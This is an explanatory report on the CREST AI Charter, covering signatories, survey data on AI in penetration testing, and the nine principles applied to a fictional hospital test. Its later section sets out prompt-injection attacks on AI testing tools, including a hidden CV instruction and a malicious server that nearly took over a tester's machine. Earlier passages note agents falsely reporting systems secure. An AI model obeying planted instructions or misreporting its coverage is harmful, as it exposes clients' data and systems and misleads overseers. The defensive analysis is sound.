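# The CREST AI Charter for cybersecurity firms

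## What is the CREST AI Charter, and who signed it?

The CREST AI Charter is a voluntary public commitment by cybersecurity firms to follow nine principles when using artificial intelligence (AI) in the services they sell. CREST, an international not-for-profit body that accredits such firms, presented it to the press on 9 July 2026. Poireault (2026) reported 73 founding signatories that day in *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms*, an article in the trade publication Infosecurity Magazine.

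The CREST AI Charter covers how cybersecurity firms use AI on their clients' systems and data. Its founding signatories are firms that clients hire to test and defend computer systems of every kind. A newcomer could reasonably misread the title of Computer Weekly's *Cyber body Crest launches AI security charter* to mean that AI developers had promised to protect their models from theft or attack.

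CREST handles the security of AI products separately from the charter. In August 2026 it launched an accreditation for firms that test applications built on large language models, AI systems trained on text that write and analyse text and code. Tarre (2026) reported in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that the accreditation concerns whether a firm has the skill to test a client's AI. A firm could sign the charter without having tested an AI system, as long as it supported the principles for its own use of AI.

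### What security firms do for their clients

The charter's history centres on the penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a client's systems to find and report weaknesses before a criminal exploits them. The client and provider first agree a scope, which sets out the systems the testers may attack, the methods they may use and the times they may work. A scope might include a company's website and office network, exclude its payroll database, and forbid anything likely to crash a server during business hours. The testers then map the systems, list the programs and accounts they can reach, and look for a way in. If a guessed password opens an ordinary employee's account, they may try to use it to gain an administrator's powers. Their report to the client gives evidence for each weakness and advice on repairing it. Much of this work would be a crime without the client's permission,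 so going outside the scope is serious even when it does no damage.

CREST's descriptions of the signatories mention several related services. A vulnerability assessment searches for known weaknesses, usually without exploiting them. A threat-led penetration test imitates a particular real attacker, often on live systems, and financial regulators often require one. Threat intelligence is research into who the attackers are and how they operate.

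Other services are defensive. A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's networks, often around the clock, and sorts the alerts that monitoring software produces, most of which turn out to be harmless. Incident response starts after an attacker has got in. The responders work out how it happened, shut the attacker out and help the client recover.

This work requires access that a client would refuse to almost any other supplier. Testers may hold working passwords and copies of confidential records by the end of a job. A security operations centre needs logs from across the client's network and sometimes the power to disconnect machines, and incident responders often need administrator accounts. In *60-plus organisations pledge support for CREST’s AI Charter*, Sims says this privileged access is why responsible use of AI matters so much in the trade.

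AI adds new ways for that access to go wrong. An analyst who pastes a client's logs into a commercial chatbot may send them to another company, perhaps in another country. An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running commands to reach a goal, could attack a machine that the client had excluded from the scope. Compare the Cloud's *CREST AI Charter signs up 60 cybersecurity firms across 17 countries* concludes that the stakes are higher in cybersecurity than in most industries when an AI tool behaves unexpectedly during a job.

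Clients have trouble judging any of this for themselves, because a report that lists few weaknesses may mean that the systems are sound or that the testers were careless. CREST has existed since 2006 to help buyers tell the difference. A company that wants to join submits the policies, processes and procedures behind its services, which CREST assesses before approving membership and checks more lightly each year. Accredited companies and the individuals on CREST's register sign a code of conduct. CREST also examines practitioners, and says it has awarded 6,000 certifications and has contacts with more than 40 governments and regulators. It is a membership body without regulatory powers, so the rules it writes for the industry come largely from people who work in it.

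### From a roundtable to a charter

The charter grew out of research into penetration testing. CREST surveyed 62 cybersecurity providers in 19 countries about their use of AI, and in February 2026 it discussed the findings with senior experts from its member companies at a roundtable in Abu Dhabi. Jones (2026) reports in *CREST Research* that nine principles came out of that meeting. CREST published the survey report on 31 March, when Simpson (2026) announced it as the first in a broader initiative on AI in cybersecurity services.

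Infosecurity Magazine also dates the first publication of the principles to March. CREST then revised them, and the current text is dated 22 May 2026. Between the roundtable and the finished list, CREST reviewed existing frameworks, took contributions from members and comments from industry leaders at its events, and had its technical committee validate the result. A CREST spokesperson told Poireault that a key factor in choosing the principles was "what sets AI-driven cyber services apart from traditional ones". The choice of topics reflects this, since clients of a traditional penetration test, for instance, don't need to ask whether their data will be used to train a model.

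The nine principles, under the names that CREST gives them, are:

1. Accountability and governance
2. Transparency of use
3. Documentation and auditability
4. Boundaries and control
5. Data handling, sovereignty and client control
6. Security and confidentiality
7. Secure development of AI tooling
8. Supply chain assurance
9. Resilience and business continuity

The idea of a charter came later than the principles, or at least CREST was slower to commit to it in public. On 15 May, Jones was still describing what the principles could do "if adopted widely as a charter". Less than four weeks later, firms were announcing that they had signed one. Claranet published *Founding signatory of the CREST AI Charter* (2026) on 9 June, three days before CREST's own announcement, *60+ cybersecurity organisations become founding signatories of the CREST AI Charter* (Simpson, 2026).

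CREST announced the charter's launch in a post on 12 June, so 9 July is the date of the publicity. Two signatories, NCC Group and CovertSwarm, also date the charter to June. Poireault's July article gives 9 July as the launch date, and Compare the Cloud also treated the charter as published on the day of the press launch, but Infosecurity Magazine itself switched to June in its later reports. The difference matters only when comparing signatory counts, because counts that seem to conflict over launch day were partly taken at different times.

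CREST described its model to Poireault as self-regulation and said it hoped the charter could make "regulation less necessary and the compliance burden lighter". Compare the Cloud similarly saw the launch as a sign that vendors wanted to settle governance before regulators did. But CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, called the charter "just the start" and wanted to move quickly to standards that could be independently assessed. CREST opened an accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing before the end of July.

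### How many firms signed

Published counts of the charter's signatories disagree, though less than they seem to. On 12 June, Simpson gave the number as "60+" in the headline and "~60" in the text, with signatories in 15 countries. Coverage of the July launch gives more than 60 signatories with headquarters in 17 countries, and Poireault puts the number at that launch at 73, the last exact figure in any of these reports. *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the total had passed 100 by 28 July. The most recent count, from 3 September, is still "over 100" and appears in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026), a report on the first ten firms to gain that accreditation.

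The counts differ mostly because the number of signatories grew steadily. The two July figures, "more than 60" and 73, are harder to reconcile, but they don't contradict each other, and CREST may have written its press material before the last firms signed.

CREST and the press have always described the founding signatories as about a tenth of CREST's members, or a little more, even though the number of signatories rose from 60 in June to 100 in August. The share could have stayed the same only if CREST's membership had also grown by two thirds, and it did not. CREST (2025) reported passing 400 members in 2024, a CREST press notice gives "nearly 500" accredited companies, and CREST's *Our Vision* gives over 500. The table shows the membership that each claim would imply and the share that the signatories would make up if CREST had 500 members.

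| Date in 2026 and source | Signatories | Stated share of members | Membership implied | Share of 500 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June, Simpson | about 60 | more than 10% | below about 600 | 12% |
| July launch, Sims | more than 60 | upwards of 10% | below about 730, if the true count was 73 | more than 12% |
| 9 July, Poireault | 73 | 10% | about 730 | 14.6% |
| 28 July, Poireault | over 100 | none given | – | over 20% |
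| 25 August, Tarre | more than 100 | more than 10% | below about 1,000, if the count was just over 100 | over 20% |
| 3 September, Poireault | over 100 | none given | – | over 20% |

Only the flat "10%" of 9 July is plainly wrong, since CREST would need about 730 members for it to be right. CREST probably kept "more than ten per cent", a fair description in June, in its publicity as the list grew, and somebody dropped the "more than". By late August, "more than ten per cent" was still true but far out of date, since about a fifth of the membership had signed if all the founding signatories are members, as CREST's wording suggests.

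A fifth is a respectable result for a charter less than three months old, but roughly 400 member companies had not signed, and many of them presumably use AI. In CREST's survey, 69% of the penetration testing providers used it. At that rate, about 345 of 500 members would be using AI, more than three times the number of signatories. The comparison is rough because the survey is small and its respondents may not be typical, but it still shows that a missing signature is weak evidence that a firm does not use AI.

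### Which firms signed

The founding signatories cover every service described above, and according to Sims they also test the security of applications and mobile apps. CREST's charter page lists them in Europe, North America, the Middle East and Asia-Pacific, but not in Africa or Latin America. CREST's announcements don't break the signatories down by size, but the firms that have publicised their signatures differ a good deal.

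NCC Group, a large London-listed British security consultancy, is among the best-known signatories. NCC Group (2026) announced its signature on 19 June and tied it to demand from clients and regulators for clearer standards. CovertSwarm sells simulated attacks by subscription, so its staff test a client's defences continually instead of once a year. It uses AI for continuous reconnaissance and analysis, but people choose the targets. Claranet sells continuous security testing and managed detection and response, in which the provider watches a client's systems and acts on threats. Both CovertSwarm and Claranet told customers that the principles matched the way they already worked. If that is typical, the early signatories were the firms that had to change the least to sign.

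Some signatories also have close ties to CREST. Jed Kafetz, the Claranet executive who explained the company's decision to sign, is a member of the CREST UK Council. Obrela, another founding signatory, contributed to the AI Working Group, the volunteer group that developed the principles and the charter. Such involvement is normal for a professional body, and it means that people with practical experience wrote the text, but also that some firms helped write the commitments they later signed.

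CREST's *Helping shape the future of AI in cybersecurity* lists contributors to the Working Group, including people from IBM, EY and Capgemini, which are far larger than most penetration testing firms. Taking part in the group does not amount to signing the charter, and CREST welcomes contributors from outside its membership, so the list does not show whether the industry's biggest companies have signed.

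CREST divides the signatories into two groups. Founding signatories are CREST members. Community signatories sign through a route that CREST opened later to organisations with a demonstrable interest in how AI is developed, governed or used. These can be software companies, makers of AI tools, government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure, universities, in-house security teams of large enterprises, or security providers that do not belong to CREST. Both groups support the same nine principles.

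The term "founding signatory" seems to cover firms that joined after the launch. Obrela (2026) announced on 29 July, nearly seven weeks after CREST introduced the founding group, that it had "now become" a founding signatory. NuSummit (2026), a company from Plano, Texas, announced on 5 August that it had joined the founding signatories. Firms may announce a signature some time after giving it, but Tarre described all of the more than 100 organisations in late August as founding signatories, so the group had clearly kept growing after the launch. In practice, the label seems to distinguish CREST's members from outsiders more than early signatories from late ones.

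That distinction is more useful to a client. Founding signatories are CREST members, so CREST assessed their general policies and procedures before they joined, although not necessarily their use of AI. A community signatory may be a software company or a public agency that CREST has never assessed.

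## How do security testers use AI, and what worries them?

Penetration testers use AI mostly to gather information at the start of a job and to write the report afterwards, and much less for the break-in itself. CREST found this pattern in its March 2026 survey. Pentest-Tools.com, which sells testing software, found the same pattern in *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), a survey of 158 practitioners. All 158 already used AI tools, so their answers are useful for comparing the stages of a test but not for estimating how common AI is in the trade.

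### AI at each stage of a penetration test

A test usually starts with reconnaissance, the search for public information about the client. For a retailer, that could include its web addresses, its suppliers, the job titles of its IT staff and a forgotten login page from an old loyalty scheme. A large language model can read far more of this than a person has time to, and pick out what an attacker would want. Packetlabs, a Canadian firm that has signed the charter, summarises the survey report in *CREST Reports on AI in Cybersecurity Assessments*, which lists exposed systems, employee information and third-party risks among the things AI helps testers find. Mistakes at this stage do little harm as long as somebody catches them. If the model attributes another company's server to the client, a tester can look up the owner before anyone attacks it.

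Scanning and enumeration come next. Scanning means probing the client's machines for running software and known weaknesses. Enumeration means listing details such as user accounts, shared folders and software versions. Conventional tools automated most of this long ago, but they produce much more output than testers want to read. Testers use AI to sort it, for instance to spot an outdated program that runs on both a public website and the payroll server. CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing* puts the use of AI for scanning and enumeration at 44%. In Pentest-Tools.com's survey, it was the most common use of AI, at 74%.

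AI use drops sharply at exploitation, when testers use a weakness to break into a system. Only 37% of Pentest-Tools.com's respondents used AI for exploitation and for chaining weaknesses together. Only 25% used it for post-exploitation, the work that follows a break-in, such as gaining an administrator's powers and moving from one machine to the next. A failed exploit can crash a server that customers are using, so testers want to choose the moment and the method themselves.

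AI agents can attempt an entire penetration test. NCC Group, one of the founding signatories, spent six weeks on a simplified version of AutoPentester, a research system that divides the work among six agents. Each has one task: planning the test, detecting repeated steps, generating actions, verifying results, summarising the work or writing the report. NCC Group ran the trial on local models far weaker than the best available, as a baseline for later work. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, says in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that it has also built and tested its own pipeline. But only 9% of the providers in CREST's survey reported using autonomous, agent-based testing.

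That 9% is a poor guide to what agents can do now. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, built by the UK's AI Security Institute. On the same day, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) described a review of 111 studies in which agents lost track of passwords, login sessions and routes between one stage of an attack and the next. For example, an agent might find a password on the first machine but fail to try it on the third. The two reports are compatible if most of those studies used older models, which is likely because research takes a long time to publish. Mistakes also matter less on a range than on a client's network, where crashing a server can lose the client business.

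Before reporting a weakness, a tester should validate it by showing that it exists and that an attacker could use it. A scanner may flag a server because its software reports an old version number, even though the supplier has fixed the flaw without changing the number. The tester checks by trying a harmless version of the attack. AI can help to write that demonstration, but in Pentest-Tools.com's survey only 37% of practitioners named exploit validation as something AI tools do best. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account of trials in its own departments, describes a set-up in which AI agents also did the validation, with a final step to confirm that each finding was viable. Participants produced 407 findings, including some that were critical and previously unknown and others that the departments already knew about and had contained by other means.

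Reporting is the most common use of AI in CREST's survey, at 47%. A tester gives the model rough notes and evidence, and it drafts the technical description, the advice on fixes and a summary for non-technical directors. In Pentest-Tools.com's survey, 69% used AI to write reports and 62% said AI tools performed best on report quality. Reporting suits AI because the tester already has the evidence and can check each sentence against it. It is less safe for the client's confidential information, because a draft report lists the weaknesses in the client's security.

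Security testers mostly use general-purpose AI products. Packetlabs lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Ollama (a program for running models on one's own computer) among the tools that providers use most. Specialist AI testing platforms have sold less well than many expected. Providers doubted that they could reproduce or explain these platforms' results.

### Testing CREST's survey

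The table converts CREST's percentages into numbers of firms, assuming all 62 providers answered every question. It also gives a 95% range for each figure, calculated as if CREST had chosen the firms at random.

| Finding | Share | Number of firms | Range for a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in penetration testing | 69% | 43 | 58–81% |
| Use more AI than a year earlier | 76% | 47 | 65–86% |
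| Expect clients to ask about AI in testing | 85% | 53 | 77–94% |
| Use AI for reporting | 47% | 29 | 34–59% |
| Use AI for scanning and enumeration | 44% | 27 | 31–56% |
| Use autonomous, agent-based testing | 9% | no whole number fits | – |

The ranges are wide, up to 12 percentage points either way. The survey is good evidence that most of these providers use AI, but it doesn't show that reporting is a more common use than scanning, because their counts differ by only two firms.

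The numbers are also not quite consistent. If 43 firms use AI in penetration testing, 47 cannot have increased that use over the past year. Some firms may have been thinking of AI elsewhere in the business, or CREST may have left out those that skipped a question. The 9% is also odd, because five firms out of 62 would be 8% and six would be 10%.

CREST may have calculated the percentages for particular uses from only the 43 firms that use AI. In that case, 47%, 44% and 9% would correspond to 20, 19 and 4 firms. Other totals also fit, so this is a guess. If it is right, only about a third of all the providers use AI for reporting, and about 6% use autonomous testing.

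A bigger problem is that the sample was not random. Simpson (2026) describes the respondents as CREST-accredited organisations, and a two-person consultancy outside the membership may work differently. CREST has about 500 members and heard from roughly one in eight. Firms keen on AI were probably more willing to answer questions about it, which would raise the 69%. A firm that lets an agent run freely on clients' networks might prefer not to tell the body that accredits it, which would lower the 9%. The ranges in the table don't account for either effect.

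Some later reports described the survey's findings as covering more than penetration testing. Jones wrote in May that 69% of the respondents were using AI "in penetration testing workflows". By July, Poireault was reporting that 69% of "cybersecurity providers" used AI in daily service delivery, and Computer Weekly was reporting that AI use had grown among three quarters of "security services providers". The respondents were cybersecurity providers, but CREST had asked them about penetration testing, and the new wording also covers incident response and security operations centres. The change may have begun with CREST, since Sims, whose article reads much like a press release, presents both figures as part of a "broader" trend in service delivery. Security World Market's *Crest launches additional cyber security AI standard* kept to "penetration testing providers".

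The closest outside comparison is a survey of 536 practitioners worldwide by SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation. It found that 61% used AI in red team work, which means imitating attackers to test an organisation's defences. That is close to CREST's 69%, and like CREST, SANS found fast growth, with use up from 33% in 2025. The comparison is loose because SANS counted people and CREST counted firms, and fourteen technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, sponsored the SANS survey. Only 27% of the SANS practitioners called their use of AI mature. Use is higher among specialists. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% of 26 threat-led testing providers had gone beyond experiments.

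### What the Abu Dhabi roundtable added

Jones reports that experts at the February roundtable in Abu Dhabi used AI in penetration tests for reconnaissance, enumeration, reviewing system configurations, writing reports and checking their quality. In some organisations, AI had cut preparation and reporting from weeks to days.

They also described its use in security operations centres, where it helps serious cases reach a senior analyst sooner. One faulty laptop can trigger the same alert two hundred times in a night. AI groups the duplicates, filters out alerts that are probably harmless and adds context to the rest, such as whose laptop it is and whether that person normally works at 3 a.m.

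The participants were more cautious about using AI for core testing, on live systems, and in reports that a client or regulator will rely on heavily. One of them said, "The AI guard rail is me." That describes well how the trade worked at the time, but this safeguard depends on the person having the time and knowledge to check the AI's work.

Jones says that faster work with AI doesn't directly cost clients less, partly because a firm that uses AI carefully has to pay for developers, data scientists, validation and review. Suppose a provider quotes ten days for a test, including four for preparation and writing. If AI halves those four days but checking its work takes a day, the provider saves only one day, and it still has to pay for the software and the people who maintain it.

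Many providers say they also put the time they save into deeper investigation, broader coverage or faster delivery. This is plausible, but providers have an obvious reason to prefer selling a better test at the old price to selling the same test for less. Jones gives no figures for costs or prices. A client could fairly ask which extra systems the testers examined in the time they saved.

### The failures that testers describe

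The best-documented complaint is about invented findings. One practitioner told Pentest-Tools.com about a tool that produced 300 findings, 250 of which were junk and took two days to sort out. Some were duplicates, some were flaws nobody could exploit, and some cited entries that don't exist in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. False or fabricated findings were the biggest frustration with AI testing tools for 51 of 156 practitioners. Of the 147 who had used AI to generate findings, 27% said more than a quarter of the results needed substantial manual checking.

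Checking at that rate soon becomes a staffing problem. Only a fifth of the practitioners had a procedure for handling more than 500 possible weaknesses from one job, and 30% said that many would be unmanageable. Pentest-Tools.com sells software for this kind of work, so it benefits from such concerns, but its respondents' complaints match what CREST heard from providers.

Missed weaknesses are harder to catch than invented findings because they leave testers nothing to check. Muncaster (2026), in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*, reports on two surveys of around 450 security professionals by Cobalt, which sells testing led by people. In the surveys, 78% said that fully automated scanners had missed critical vulnerabilities, and the share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation fell from 29% to 9% in a year. Practitioners told Pentest-Tools.com that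 AI is worst at finding flaws in business logic, where the software works as programmed. For example, if a shop's website accepts an order for minus three televisions and refunds the price, it shows no error, but a person would notice the problem at once because they know how shops work.

False confidence makes both kinds of error harder to catch. A model describes a flaw it has made up as confidently as a real one. SANS Institute points out that a generated report can include a severity rating and a plausible demonstration for a bug that does not exist in the client's system. An agent can also give false assurance. If its login has expired, it might spend an hour testing only the sign-in page, then report that the customer portal is secure. A hurried tester who reads only the summary would pass the mistake on.

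Providers also complained that they could not explain what the AI produced. A model might rate a weakness as critical one day and moderate the next, from the same evidence. A client deciding whether to take a system offline needs a reason for the rating. Security operations centres have the same difficulty. Darktrace, which sells AI security products, surveyed 1,540 people in 14 countries for its *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). It found that 74% of respondents were limiting what AI could do by itself until it became easier to explain, yet 89% said they had good visibility into its reasoning. If both percentages cover all respondents, at least 63% gave both answers. They may have learned that an AI system can give a convincing reason that isn't the true one.

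Weak audit trails can make it impossible to establish what an AI tool did during a test. Suppose a client's booking system fails during a test and the client asks whether the testers caused it. A tester who typed the commands by hand would normally have a timestamped log. If an AI tool chose and sent the commands, and the provider kept only the final summary, nobody can answer the client's question. The roundtable participants linked this risk to poorly documented tools that firms had built without proper software engineering.

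The participants also worried about what Jones calls "lightweight wrappers", products that are little more than a user interface and some instructions on top of another company's model. A provider might advertise an AI testing engine as its own when the engine forwards the client's scan results to a commercial chatbot. The chatbot's developer could change the model overnight, so the tool might miss a flaw it found last week. The client may also not know that a third company is handling its data.

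Such arrangements make it hard to say who is liable when something goes wrong. If an agent deletes a client's records, the client will blame the provider. The provider may blame the firm that sold it the tool, and that firm may blame the company that trained the model. Each of these companies may have a contract that limits its liability. Jones reports that when a tool directs a sequence of actions without clear controls, it is even harder to reconstruct who decided what.

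Clients' worries differ somewhat. The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026) reports a survey of 500 leaders by Intruder, another security vendor, in which 55% said they used AI penetration testing. Their main concerns were the privacy of their data and the safety of their live systems, ahead of the quality of the results. This is understandable, since a leak or a crash harms the client directly, while a poor finding first wastes the tester's time. Clients may therefore ask providers where their data went before they ask about accuracy.

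## What do the nine principles ask of a firm?

The nine principles consist of 24 sentences, most of which begin with "We". They are written in the present tense, so a firm that supports them is describing how it already works, whereas technical standards usually use "shall" or "must" to set requirements. Many of the sentences contain a qualifier such as "proportionate", "relevant" or "material". CREST needed some flexibility because the principles have to suit penetration testers, incident responders and security operations centres, but the qualifiers also leave each firm to decide what counts as proportionate, relevant or material.

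Imagine that a hospital in England hires a provider to test its patient portal, where patients read test results, book appointments and write to their doctors. The test runs for ten working days from Monday 8 June 2026. Its scope covers the portal and its login page, but not the connected prescribing system. The testers use a large language model, which the American company Anthropic runs in the cloud, to read the portal's pages, sort scan results and draft the report. They start with Claude Opus 4.8 and on Wednesday switch to the more capable Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released the day before. The hospital and the provider are fictional, but the models, Anthropic's terms and what happened to Fable 5 that Friday are real.

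### 1. Accountability and governance

A firm defines the scope and purpose of its AI use, assesses how that use could affect the client, and applies oversight, testing and controls to match. The aim is to prevent AI use that nobody decided on, such as a tester in a hurry using whichever chatbot is already open.

Before the hospital test, the provider could write a one-page note stating that the model may read pages, sort results and draft text, but may not send anything to the portal by itself. The note would also list the main dangers, such as a patient's record ending up on another company's servers. A dated note is good evidence of compliance, especially alongside a list of approved tools and the results of any trials. A general AI policy is weaker evidence, because the provider could have written it without thinking about this hospital.

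The controls have to be "proportionate to the nature, scale and risk of the AI use", which is sensible because low-risk tools such as spelling checkers don't need formal approval. However, the firm judges the risk itself and can get it wrong. For example, it may seem harmless to ask a chatbot to tidy the English in a draft report, but the draft may describe every known way into a client's portal.

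Accountability appears only in the principle's title. Simpson wrote at the launch that buyers increasingly want to know "who is accountable for decisions and outcomes", but neither sentence under the title commits a firm to naming anyone, so the hospital would be wise to ask the firm who is accountable.

### 2. Transparency of use

The provider tells the hospital about relevant AI use that may affect the service, the contract, decisions, or the hospital's data or risk. This includes AI in products the provider buys from others. Where relevant, the provider also explains how it uses the AI and what the benefits, limitations and risks are.

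A useful notice could be four sentences long: "The testers use Claude Opus 4.8 to read pages and draft the report. This lets them examine more of the portal in ten days. The model sometimes produces false findings, so a tester checks each one. It can also miss flaws, so the testers examine the login page and the patient records by hand." Without the notice, the hospital might assume a person had read every page, and choose this provider over a rival for that reason.

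The word "relevant" is hard to apply to some uses of AI. A model that ranks findings clearly counts and a spelling checker clearly doesn't, but other uses fall in between. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot how an unfamiliar piece of hospital software works, without naming the hospital. The tester has shared no client data, but the answer may influence what they try next, so two honest providers could disagree about whether to mention the chatbot.

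This principle is less strict than press reports made it sound. CREST did not promise the "absolute transparency" or notice "whenever AI is used" that Poireault described, or that customers would be "fully informed", as Computer Weekly put it. Some signatories do go that far themselves. CovertSwarm, for example, tells customers that they will always know which AI tools are active in their engagement and what those tools touch.

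To check compliance, the hospital could compare the notice with the provider's logs or its bills from AI companies. It would find a mismatch, because the notice names Opus 4.8 and the testers moved to Fable 5 on Wednesday. CREST set no time limit for giving or updating a notice, so the provider could wait until its final report to mention the switch, when the hospital can no longer object.

### 3. Documentation and auditability

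Under this principle, a firm documents its AI use, how it reached its conclusions and how it validated them. It keeps records so that its own staff or outsiders can review the work and trace its reports back to evidence.

On Thursday 11 June, the model flags that patients' letters have numbered web addresses, so one patient may be able to open another's letter. A tester confirms this with two dummy accounts. A good record would contain the exact model, the material the tester gave it and its suggestion. It would also show who tested the suggestion, when, from which account and with what result. An auditor could then trace any finding in the report back to the moment somebody confirmed it. If the provider can do this for a finding the auditor picks at random, that is much better evidence than a written procedure for keeping logs.

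Under the CREST AI Charter, records need only support "proportionate" assurance "where appropriate", and the charter sets no minimum period for keeping them. If the provider deleted its logs in August, nobody could tell the hospital's privacy officer in September whether the testers had opened any real patient's letter.

Keeping everything also creates a risk of theft. The fullest logs are the best evidence of what the testers did, but they may also contain patients' letters, which a thief would want. The provider could mask patients' names, or give the logs to the hospital at the end of the job. CREST leaves firms to decide how to weigh the evidence against the risk.

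### 4. Boundaries and control

Under the charter, "suitably competent personnel" oversee a firm's AI, including any that acts autonomously. They review its outputs, challenge its decisions and intervene where needed. The firm keeps AI within its own controls and, where relevant, the scope agreed with the client. It also uses technical and procedural measures to stop anyone using AI for an unauthorised purpose.

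The hospital left its prescribing system out of the scope because doctors use it all day to order medicines. If an AI tool followed a link from the portal into that system and began probing it, the testers would be attacking a system without permission. A firewall rule that lets the tool reach only the portal's addresses would prevent this, even when no tester is watching. The provider could add a procedural control by requiring a tester to approve any action that changes a record.

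Good evidence would include the firewall's settings, its log of blocked connections, and examples of testers overruling the model. If the testers accepted all 200 of the model's suggestions, the hospital should ask how carefully they read them.

"Where relevant" looks strange next to the scope, because every penetration test has a scope. CREST was probably thinking of other services, such as round-the-clock monitoring. "Suitably competent" is looser, since CREST did not tie it to its own exams or any others.

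The wording also permits a good deal of autonomy, since an agent could choose its own next step in a test as long as a competent person was overseeing it. CovertSwarm holds itself to a stricter rule, under which human operators decide on findings, escalation and conclusions. Neither rule settles whether a person can keep up with a fast tool in practice.

### 5. Data handling, sovereignty and client control

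The principle on client data is the firmest of the nine and has almost none of the qualifiers found in the others. CREST asks firms to tell clients how AI may use their data, whether anyone may train models on it, and whether the data may leave the client's organisation, the firm or the agreed jurisdictions. It also asks them to use and store the data only as agreed.

In the example, a page with a patient's name and blood test goes from the hospital's server to the tester's computer and then to Anthropic. The provider can replace names and patient numbers with placeholders before sending the page to Anthropic. Some identifying details will still be missed, because patients write things like "my sister Anna works on your ward".

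Anthropic promises in *API and data retention* never to train models on retained data without the customer's express permission. It offers a data residency setting for customers who care where processing happens, and "zero data retention", under which it doesn't store prompts or answers once it has replied. Otherwise, how long it keeps a tester's material depends on the model and features the tester uses.

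| Material | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers, most models | Not kept by default |
| Prompts and answers, Fable 5 and other "Covered Models" | At least 30 days |
| Large batches of requests for later processing | 29 days |
| Data in the container where the model runs code | Up to 30 days |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Sessions that Anthropic's automated safety systems flag | Up to 2 years |

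The flagged sessions matter to security testers in particular, since their requests can look a lot like an attacker's.

The switch to Fable 5 therefore changes what happens to the hospital's data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* dates the 30-day rule to 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 came out. A customer with zero data retention must turn on 30-day storage for a workspace before using the model there. If the provider promised the hospital on 1 June that no AI company would store its data, that promise became false when somebody turned on storage on 10 June. The provider would have broken this principle even though no data leaked, unless the hospital had agreed to the change. A dated data-flow diagram and a record of the account's settings would show whether the provider kept its promise.

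CREST does not forbid training on client data. A provider could do it if it told the client and the contract covered it, and a broad clause about "improving our services" might be enough. CovertSwarm rules out training on client data altogether, and the hospital should want the same wording in its own agreement.

### 6. Security and confidentiality

AI work creates new material that needs protecting. Besides client data, CREST lists prompts, outputs and "AI-generated artefacts", which could include a script that demonstrates a weakness. A tester's prompt may contain a working password for the portal, and the AI's answer may describe a way to reach patients' letters. Anyone who stole the chat history would get the results of the test.

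The provider could give the hospital's job its own workspace, allow access only to the testers assigned to it, encrypt the records and delete them on a fixed date. An access list and a deletion record would be reasonable evidence. CREST asks for "appropriate" controls, and what is appropriate depends on how sensitive the data is. Controls that suit a restaurant's booking page would be too weak for medical records. The provider also tells the hospital how it secures the data, so the hospital can object.

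### Prompt injection against testing tools

Testers also have to protect the AI tool from prompt injection, because the systems it examines may contain planted text that it reads as an instruction. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in text that someone enters into the model themselves, from indirect injection, in outside material such as a web page, an email, a retrieved record or a response from another tool. Testers mostly have to worry about the indirect kind. In a patient portal, for example, any patient can write a message to a doctor, and an earlier intruder could have left text too.

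In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a prompt injection in which a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. Such attacks are harder to prevent than SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, but a language model doesn't separate them, since it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection and should concentrate on limiting the damage.

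Planted text may make a chatbot give a bad answer, but it can also make a testing tool take a harmful action, such as skipping the page with the serious flaw, sending a patient's letter to an outsider or probing the prescribing system. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) argues that existing safeguards suit these tools badly. Developers designed those safeguards for chatbots, assuming that a person is watching, the input is trustworthy and the output is only text. Autonomous testing agents work alone for long stretches, read input from potentially hostile systems and turn the model's output into commands.

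Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) demonstrated the danger in practice in *Cybersecurity AI*. They set up a malicious web server and had an AI testing tool examine it. All 14 variants of their attack worked against the unprotected tool. In one demonstration, the tool was ready in under 20 seconds to give the server's owner control of the tester's computer, but the researchers stopped it. After they added four layers of defence, none of the attacks succeeded, and fewer than 0.1% of harmless inputs set off a false alarm.

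That result is encouraging, but Mayoral-Vilches's company develops the tool, and the two researchers tested their own defences against their own attacks. A criminal who studied the defences first might succeed more often. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, so the hospital would have reason to worry if a provider said its tool was immune.

### 7. Secure development of AI tooling

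Under the seventh principle, a firm uses secure practices when it develops AI tools or connects them to other systems, and it reviews and maintains them throughout their lives so that they stay reliable and "properly governed". The principle addresses the complaint from the Abu Dhabi roundtable that firms had built tools without proper software engineering.

For prompt injection, secure development means assuming, when designing the tool, that planted text will sometimes succeed. David C recommends fixed safeguards outside the model and passes on a rule that when a model reads someone's text, its powers should drop to that person's level. While the hospital's tool reads patients' messages, it should be able to do no more than a patient could. Penetration testers can't follow this rule fully, because a tool with only a patient's powers would be of little use for breaking in. They can instead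 have one part of the tool read untrusted pages and a separate part run commands that a tester has approved.

David C also suggests logging tool use and watching for failed attempts, since an attacker will probably need several tries. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath identify memory as another weak point. A tool that remembers earlier jobs could carry planted text from one client's test into the next, so the provider should clear the tool's memory before testing the hospital.

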